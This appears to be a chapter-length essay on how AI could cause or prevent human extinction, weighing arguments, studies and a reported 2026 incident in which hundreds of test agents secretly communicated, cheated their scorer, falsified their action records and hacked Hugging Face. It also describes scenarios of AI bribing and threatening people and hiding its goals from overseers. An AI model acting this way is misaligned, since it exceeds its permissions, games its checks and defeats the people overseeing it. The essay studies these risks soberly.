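Faster, Please! notes one exception in Jones's work, which is that people might rationally accept more risk if AI could greatly lengthen their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) similarly compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. Counting only expected years of life, a person with 40 years left who could expect 1,000 more with a friendly superintelligence would break even at a 96% risk of death. Bostrom's models also allow for safety research, discounting and the diminishing value of extra years, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's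 *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the strategy he favours is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

This is an argument for accepting the risk, and it does not show that the risk is smaller. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that Bostrom set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, criticising both Bostrom and an earlier paper by Amodei.

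A simple calculation helps with the question Bostrom set aside. Suppose a safe superintelligence would eliminate every other risk as soon as it arrived, an assumption that favors speed. Delaying it by *D* years then adds a risk of *sD*, where *s* is the yearly risk from everything else. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than 1 percentage point if *s* is 0.1%, 0.1 points if *s* is 0.01%, and 0.01 points if *s* is 0.001%. For example, if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and *s* were 0.01%, the delay would have to lower that chance to below 9.9%.

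The case for slowing AI is stronger for omnicide than for catastrophe in general, because nuclear war and climate change seem very unlikely to kill almost everyone. Engineered diseases are the main reason for doubt. If they already pose a risk of 0.1% a year, and AI would end it, delaying AI by a decade would add about one percentage point of risk.

Commenters under leopold's post disagreed about whether delay lowers the risk from AI. One cited two arguments that it does. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thinks that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives safety more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people, whereas safety depends on insights that have to come one after another. Another commenter replied that the outcome depends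 on the effort people put into safety, and that people in a poor and reckless world could waste any amount of extra time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes a middle position, arguing that if transformative AI is near, even a few years in which safer technologies come first could be valuable.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, raises the possibility that AI will cause a very high peak in the hazard rate, which the world has not yet begun to climb. The peak's height alone is no reason to slow down, because with pure state risk, crossing the peak faster reduces the total risk however high it is. There is a reason to slow down if people can lower the peak before they reach it, for instance by putting a larger share of resources into safety while growth continues.

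| Question | Answer that favours slowing | Answer that favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| What makes AI dangerous? | Developing it, especially in haste | Remaining for long at a half-safe stage |
| What limits safety research? | Time, because the steps come in sequence | Money and effort, which growth provides |
| How dangerous is the world without AI? | Other risks of omnicide are small | Other risks are large, and AI would remove them |
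| What would slow down? | Only the most dangerous AI work | Research in general, including defences |
| Who would slow down? | All the leading developers | Only the most careful ones |

The last row may matter most. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. It could also come too early and leave people unwilling to pause later. A race creates the opposite danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish developers would deploy AGI at a higher risk than would be rational for humanity as a whole. If better safety techniques lower the risk, these developers may deploy sooner. An agreement that bound all the leading developers would reduce both problems, and it would have to cover only a few companies and governments as long as the most capable systems remain extremely expensive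 to build.

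## AI as a cause of omnicide in its own right

A hydrogen bomb stays in its silo until somebody launches it. For a long time AI systems also depended on people to act. They sorted pictures or answered questions, and a person decided what to do with the result. Companies now also run AI agents, which choose their own steps in carrying out a task and can work on computers for days with little supervision. If such agents became much more capable, they could choose which weapons to use or invent new ones, so AI might be more than another weapon for people to use.

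The AI system would then be an actor, though not necessarily a conscious or malicious one. Here, a system has a goal if it reliably picks actions that lead to some outcome and switches to others when the first ones fail.

### Five routes to omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree to sort omnicides that involve AI into five categories. An omnicide is unintentional if no one, human or machine, meant to kill. Otherwise, the category depends on whether the intention lay with a state, another institution such as a company, individuals, or an AI system itself. Every possible case fits at least one category, and a case that fits several goes into the first of these that applies.

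| Who means to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines outcompete people for land and income, and people starve |
| A state | Automated border defences answer each other's attacks until the war is global |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds |
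| An AI system | Systems that have seized power kill the people they no longer need |

An omnicide counts as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. A war that escalated until it killed nearly everyone would therefore count as intentional omnicide, although nobody wanted that result.

In the unintentional scenario, humanity dies out without anyone setting out to end it. Humanoid robots become common, many people see them as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. Robots earn money, buy things and hold office, until they do most of the world's producing and consuming and people are a minority of voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Machines kill some of the people who rebel, but most of the others die of hunger or pollution.

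In the scenario with AI intent, a system that runs a social media service learns from human behaviour and picks up something like a desire to survive. It uses a bribe and a veiled threat to get an employee of another company to copy a more capable system for it, and the two systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people side with them, a world war follows, and the survivors live in comfort under the systems' rule. Meanwhile, the systems build an economy that runs entirely on robots. Once they no longer need people, they use the remaining ones, along with the rest of the living world, as raw material. The scenario doesn't fit neatly under AI intent, since people on both sides of the war also meant to kill.

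Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories as possibilities, for readers who cannot imagine how AI could kill everyone. A coherent story is not evidence that its ending is likely, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely. The dates, such as 2030 for robots joining the workforce in unionised fleets, deserve no weight as forecasts. The tree is more useful because it shows that no single remedy covers every case. A perfectly obedient AI would rule out the last route, but a government could still use such an AI to fight a war.

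### The argument that people would lose control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this would follow almost inevitably from building superintelligence with anything like present methods. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is much more cautious. It judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

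The argument for omnicide has five steps:

1. Companies will build superintelligence.
2. It will pursue goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Nobody will discover and correct this in time.
4. It will be able to overpower humanity.
5. Having done so, it will kill all or almost all humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nothing makes the human brain the upper limit of intelligence and that companies are spending enormous sums to go beyond it, but they don't give a date for superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued that language models cannot reach even human-level intelligence because they don't properly understand how the physical world works. If he is right, superintelligence will need a different design and may take longer. His objection is mainly about timing and method, since he doesn't rule out machines surpassing people.

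The claim about unintended goals rests on how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and whatever internal tendencies produce high scores survive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced a species that invented contraception. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, replied to earlier versions of the argument in 2023 that AI developers have far more control than evolution had. Developers can inspect and change every number in the system, choose what it learns from, and test it as often as they like. This weakens the analogy, but developers can see every number without understanding what billions of them do together.

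Even a badly trained system would do little harm if people noticed the problem and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to conceal an unwanted goal, since its developers would change the goal if they saw it. The International AI Safety Report gives this worry some support, because it found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety need not depend on a system's goals. Developers can restrict an AI system's permissions and monitor its actions, just as a bank limits what each clerk can do and audits the accounts. This is the best reason to think that people could keep control, but it assumes that companies will install such safeguards everywhere and that the systems won't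 learn to defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people would have only one chance with the first system able to kill them, and that lessons from weaker systems might not apply to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can know how an AI system would overpower eight billion people, just as a beginner who plays a chess engine can be sure of losing without knowing how. But chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board, whereas an AI system would start with no body and no factories, on computers that belong to somebody else. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. The gap between the two would be much smaller if companies and governments had already given AI systems control of robots, money and weapons. Remote survivors would then also be less safe than in a nuclear winter, because the winter would end but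 machines could keep searching for them for decades.

The last step matters more for omnicide than for existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to be indifferent to people rather than hostile. It could still kill them because they take up land and energy and might build a rival system, or because the waste heat from its unlimited industry made the Earth uninhabitable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has replied that such a powerful system would use almost none of its resources to spare humanity, so even slight concern for people might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that training would happen to produce even that much concern for actual living people. Nobody can test either view. A system that still needed humans to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, at least until machines could replace them.

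If each step had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of omnicide by this route would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Modest disagreements about the steps therefore produce much larger disagreements about the conclusion. The calculation can also mislead, because people who split an argument into many steps often forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have come true.

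### The Hugging Face incident

Some evidence about the middle steps comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on practice tasks, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and files, and sent more than 70,000 of them, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that no human directed these actions.

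The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, which was a surprisingly petty aim. Many of them had received impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused. One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

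OpenAI's findings are good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. It found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced some of the cheating. The agents also cooperated on a scale that surprised the investigators. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

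The incident is weaker evidence that people could not have stopped them. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it calculates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its infrastructure became rarer, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more. Those are the company's own figures, and its response at the time was less impressive. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the company did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

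The agents also did not try very hard to deceive people. They did try to falsify the records of their own actions, but to fool the automatic scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small successful tests of a way to falsify these records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary published under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

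Nothing suggests that the agents wanted to kill anyone, and doing so would not have improved their scores. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Its staff spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI analysis they considered unreliable. People regained control, and OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the main model and strengthened its safeguards.

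OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators thinks it might be the last warning shot (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require AI systems to hate people, and it is troubling that hundreds of agents knowingly broke into another company's computers for something as trivial as a test score. The incident is a reason to expect dangerous events to begin more often, but it is almost no evidence of what share of them would kill nearly everyone.

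### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot work without humans. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even dictators some reason to keep people fed and educated. Ideologies that ruin their followers' communities tend to die out with those communities. If AI systems did most of the work, fought the wars and produced most of what people read, all these pressures would weaken. People could then lose control even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

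Nobody would have to choose the outcome. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Voters could demand restrictions, but the companies that profited from automation would have more and more money to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

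They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making things for customers who have no money. Relative disempowerment could be a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but only absolute disempowerment could lead to omnicide. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in the process, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

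Meeting those needs would be cheap in a rich world. Two dollars a day for each of 8.3 billion people comes to about 6 trillion dollars a year, or 5% of the world's present output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same sum would be 0.5%. People would starve in such an economy only if whoever controlled it refused this small expense and no government could make them pay. Famines have occurred in countries that had enough food, so the idea is not absurd. But going from lost influence to starvation is a large additional step, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence much more fully than how they would then die.

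Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the slide would get that far. He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedbacks that make matters worse, as if society would drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by making its customers withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could cause political upheaval before anyone had built it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

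Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but he is right that they give it too little attention. His objection is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect safety, because the conflict could itself be deadly. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about a robotics company, the killing starts when a government tries to bring the company under control. Resistance also works best early. A general strike puts pressure on employers only while they still need workers, so people would have to act before their loss of influence had become obvious.

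### One more actor among many

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) starts from the premise that an intelligence, however great, can do harm only through what Sotos calls peripheral systems, such as weapons, laboratories, power grids or people who will listen to it. Stalin had an ordinary human brain, yet his government killed about a million people in two years of peace, which he could not have done in Switzerland. Dangerous peripheral systems already exist under human control, so a hostile superintelligence would at first be just one more actor that could misuse them. If Sotos is right, the attention given to superintelligence is misplaced.

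To measure how much one more name matters, Sotos uses his earlier model of many people who are each able to end civilisation. He supposes that there are 3,000 such people, all molecular biologists, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. Together they produce a hazard rate of 0.3% a year, so the median survival time is

0.693/0.003 ≈ 231 years.

With 3,000 biologists, the median time to omnicide is 231 years, and adding a superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is only 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

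The result depends almost entirely on giving the AI the same odds as a biologist. Sotos does consider a much more murderous system, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and says that it would be equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. He doesn't work out what it would do to his first example. A yearly probability of 5% is a hazard rate of about 0.051, so the median becomes

0.693/(0.003 + 0.051) ≈ 13 years.

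The loss is then 218 years instead of 28 days. The table repeats the calculation for other values and for 180,000 capable people, his count of authors in genetics.

| AI's yearly chance of ending civilisation | Median with 3,000 capable people | Median with 180,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 231 years | 3.85 years |
| 1 in a million | 231 years, less 28 days | 3.85 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 224 years | 3.85 years |
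| 1 in 1,000 | 173 years | 3.83 years |
| 1 in 100 | 53 years | 3.65 years |
| 1 in 20 | 13 years | 3.00 years |

Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 people able to end civilisation is more likely than murderous software, and will arrive sooner. The right-hand column would support him, since even the most dangerous AI shortens civilisation's lifespan there by only about ten months. But if nobody today can end civilisation, a dangerous AI would account for all of the hazard in the model.

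He also argues that a superintelligence can add no more risk than humans "leave open". If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, AI could add at most one percentage point. This is true of the collapse of civilisation, the outcome he counts, but people leave most of the risk of omnicide open. To use invented shares, suppose that 1% of the collapses caused by biologists killed nearly everyone, while half of those caused by a hostile superintelligence did, since it could go on killing after the collapse. With 3,000 biologists and an AI that had a 5% chance a year of causing collapse, the biologists would contribute 0.003% a year to the hazard of omnicide and the AI about 2.6%, more than 800 times as much.

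Counting a superintelligence as one actor is doubtful too. Anyone with enough computers can run the same system thousands of times. A thousand copies would count as a thousand actors in the model if they decided independently, but as one actor with far more labour if they always made the same choice. The agents in the Hugging Face incident fell in between, since most joined the attack and a few refused. METR also thinks that together they reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

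An advanced system might also invent weapons that people don't have. Sotos allows for this but thinks such weapons would be unnecessary as long as people leave the existing ones badly guarded. That may be true of ending civilisation, but nuclear weapons and known diseases would probably leave survivors in remote places, so new inventions matter much more for omnicide. Sotos points out that they would take time to make. A plan might require seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, for example, which no amount of intelligence could produce at once. The delay would leave a "vulnerability window" in which people could still interfere. This window would be long if humans ran the factories and much shorter if robots did.

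His practical advice is sounder than his arithmetic. Tighter control of laboratories and weapons would hinder both malicious people and a hostile AI, and would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Sotos would start with biotechnology, because he expects people to design dangerous microbes with specialised software long before any machine could do so on its own initiative. He calls such programs "savants" because they far exceed human ability in one or a few fields but may be useless in the rest.

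## How AI adds to or reduces the other dangers

AI could contribute to omnicide without seizing power. It might help someone design a disease, or it might rush a government into nuclear war, but it might also help doctors stop an epidemic. In the formula δ = λ(1 − *Q*), AI can change both how often disasters begin (λ) and the share of them that kill almost everyone (1 − *Q*). Most of the available evidence is about how often disasters begin.

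### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that left a viable group of survivors did not count as extinction.

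They worked through three threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's finding on each.

| Threat | What an AI would have to achieve | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gain a role in launch decisions, deceive the people who make them, or break into the systems | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Create and spread pathogens, then reach communities that had isolated themselves | Likelihood unknown, but extinction not ruled out |
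| Malicious geoengineering | Organise the mass production of very potent greenhouse gases and hide it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it unclear |

The nuclear finding is consistent with research on nuclear winter, which suggests that some people would survive even the largest war. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. Such a disease would easily meet the definition of omnicide, so RAND's test is stricter. The team thought pathogens could in principle kill nearly everyone they reached, so the main obstacle was reaching people who had isolated themselves.

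Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable. Production on that scale would be extremely hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists detected illegal emissions of about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned refrigerant. Even a plot spread over twenty years would have to emit roughly a thousand times as much each year. Detecting the gas would not stop a producer that no government could reach, but it would give people years to act.

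RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. The last is a serious obstacle today, because power stations and data centres need human workers. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that this obstacle may shrink, because a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The list applies only to an AI that acts alone. A person who wanted everyone dead could supply the objective and use AI for the parts they found too hard.

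*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaigning group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the RAND study left out loss of control. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to kill the survivors. This is a real gap in the study, since isolated communities are much safer from one epidemic than from a permanent ruler. But the reply assumes that an AI could force humanity to surrender, and the Dutch example is a poor guide to how, because a large army had already invaded.

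RAND's team did not think it absurd that AI could cause human extinction, but they judged that this would not happen by accident in any of their three cases and that anyone attempting it would face immense constraints. They also considered combined attacks, and warned that a greatly reduced population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks it would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

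### What AI adds to biological risk

Of RAND's three threats, AI help seems most likely to matter soon for disease. Aum Shinrikyo's failure showed that people with a scientific education can still lack the practical skill to make a biological weapon. If a chatbot could supply that skill, many more people might be able to make one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest randomised trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off. Everyone worked alone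 on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no known disease.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. LLM users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single LLM.

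The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it tested separate skills rather than a whole project.

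LLMs help novices much more clearly with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On some tests, novices with LLMs matched or beat experts. In 2025, hands-on work was evidently harder for beginners than computer work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not always recognise wrong advice, and the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents.

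If each attempt's chance of success in Sotos's model were multiplied by the best estimate of 1.4, the median survival time of civilisation would fall from 135 years to about 119, assuming 10,000 capable people and 2% annual growth. At the top of the interval, it would fall to about 92. The calculation only multiplies chances that already exist, so it leaves out the larger danger that AI might make possible something nobody can do now.

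AI developers watch for that danger by setting thresholds, levels of capability that trigger stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same level of protection, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in biology. These are the companies' judgements of their own products. They show that developers could no longer be confident their models were harmless in this respect, but they don't show that somebody could use one to build a weapon.

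The laboratory trial doesn't contradict them, but it can't establish how much today's models help. It ended in August 2025, and developers have since released several generations of more capable systems. Specialised biology tools have also improved, and people have become more practised at using AI. In the trial, two fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong in an experiment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

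The trial also did not test experts. A beginner who copied a known virus might start a terrible epidemic, but killing almost everyone would probably take an organism unlike any in nature. The people closest to designing one are trained biologists, who can spot an AI system's errors and know which questions to ask. AI's help to a few specialists may therefore add more to the risk of omnicide than its help to thousands of novices.

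### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes less. After their officers detect and assess an attack, leaders who want to respond before the warheads land have only a few minutes to decide. AI could shorten this time further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition would speed up military AI in general and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. If one side's weapons can find and strike targets within minutes, the other may feel it has to fire first or let a machine respond.

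The paper gives reasons to take seriously the possibility that states will delegate launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. A weaker state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack might find full automation attractive. AI could also help an enemy break into the networks that carry orders and warnings. But the paper also notes that delegation might make decisions more rational, and AI could analyze satellite and radar data faster, leaving leaders more of their few minutes to think.

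A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 showed how much a human decision can matter. An early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellites' launch detection. A better system might not have made this mistake, but an officer who had seen an AI give correct answers for years might be less willing to overrule it when it was wrong.

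Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for such control in November 2024 (Wikipedia, *Nuclear command and control*), and an American defence official reaffirmed the policy of keeping "a human in the loop" in February 2026.

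Promises to keep a human in the loop cover the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could also shape the reports and options that reach the person who makes it. A president who had five minutes to decide and only one AI-written summary to read would still meet the terms of such a promise. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, many experts and governments worry that people could lose effective control in this way and that the danger of miscalculation would grow.

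Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios to test what advice LLMs might give, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across many versions of each scenario. In crises where the options ranged from no escalation to nuclear use, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ran from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

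The inconsistency may be more worrying than the averages, because an official who asks a model once cannot tell how firm its recommendation is. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed just 43% of the time.

Models behaved more aggressively in longer simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three LLMs played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none backed down or made a concession, even under acute pressure. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and the strong human norm against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. A large strategic attack was rare but did occur.

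These experiments are good reasons not to give launch decisions to an LLM, but they are weak evidence of how much AI has raised the danger so far. No one would die in the simulations, which may have affected the models' choices, and the designers had not built the models for this work. No government is known to have given an LLM authority over nuclear weapons. Real leaders can also ask for more information or choose an option that is not on the list.

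AI would change the risk of omnicide through nuclear war by less than it changed the risk of nuclear war itself, because not every such war would kill everyone. If AI doubled the yearly risk of major war from Hellman's estimate of 1% to 2%, and one such war in a thousand killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would rise by only 1 in 100,000.

### Faster research

A general speed-up of research could matter more than any single use of AI, because it would bring forward both weapons and defences. The size of the speed-up is hard to measure. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up in which programmers from the original group were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. It warned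 that the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers were no longer willing to do some of their work without AI.

AI's progress in science outside software is also mixed. It has advanced quickly in mathematics, where computers can check proofs immediately. In biology, AI agents working with scientists at Stanford designed 92 small antibody-like molecules against the virus that causes Covid-19, and two looked promising against newer variants in laboratory tests. The design took days, but people still had to make and test the molecules. Hong and colleagues think that trained researchers gain more from AI than novices do, because they can judge its suggestions.

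Work that a computer can do alone will therefore speed up more than work that needs factories, patients or governments. Suppose a share *f* of a project is work that AI makes *s* times as fast. The time it takes, compared with before, is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

Suppose a dangerous technique and the defence against it would each take ten years to develop without AI, and AI makes computer work ten times as fast. If computer work is 80% of the effort behind the technique but only 40% of the effort behind the defence, the technique will arrive after 2.8 years and the defence after 6.4. The world will then face the danger without protection for 3.6 years. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, that adds about 0.36 percentage points to the cumulative risk.

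The gap would favour the defenders if AI could speed up a larger share of their work than of the attackers', as it might when a weapon needs a large factory and the defence is a piece of software. Defenders can also start earlier, but only against dangers they have foreseen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that faster progress can be safer, but they assumed that protection would speed up with everything else. AI may well make that assumption false in biology, where vaccines need trials and people can misuse a design long before a regulator approves the remedy.

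### Defences that AI could strengthen

Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, discovering an outbreak fifteen days sooner means dealing with an eighth as many cases. On 31 December 2019 the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports in many languages, warned its clients about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan. However, ProMED, a service run by human editors, had published a report the night before. Governments then hesitated for several weeks, a delay that better software would not have prevented. AI could help more by analysing genetic material in sewage, which might reveal a silently spreading disease before doctors noticed any patients.

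Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that much of this software failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the group told the companies and helped repair the software, which then caught nearly all of the designs most likely to work. The case is encouraging because defenders found the weakness and fixed most of it within months, but it also shows that checks designed before the newest AI tools may need constant repair.

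AI may save little time by speeding up vaccine design. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators authorised it about eleven months later. Most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing. AI could help with both, but it might help more by finding vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, which companies could test before any outbreak. Vaccines would be of little use against mirror bacteria if those bacteria evaded the immune system, because vaccines work by training it.

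AI's protective effect is easiest to demonstrate in cyber defence. In August 2025 the finalists in an American government competition ran AI systems on widely used software into which the organisers had put 63 flaws. Without human help, the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Protecting power grids in this way would make the collapses described earlier less likely, and the same protection would make laboratories and military networks harder for a malicious person or a hostile AI to take over.

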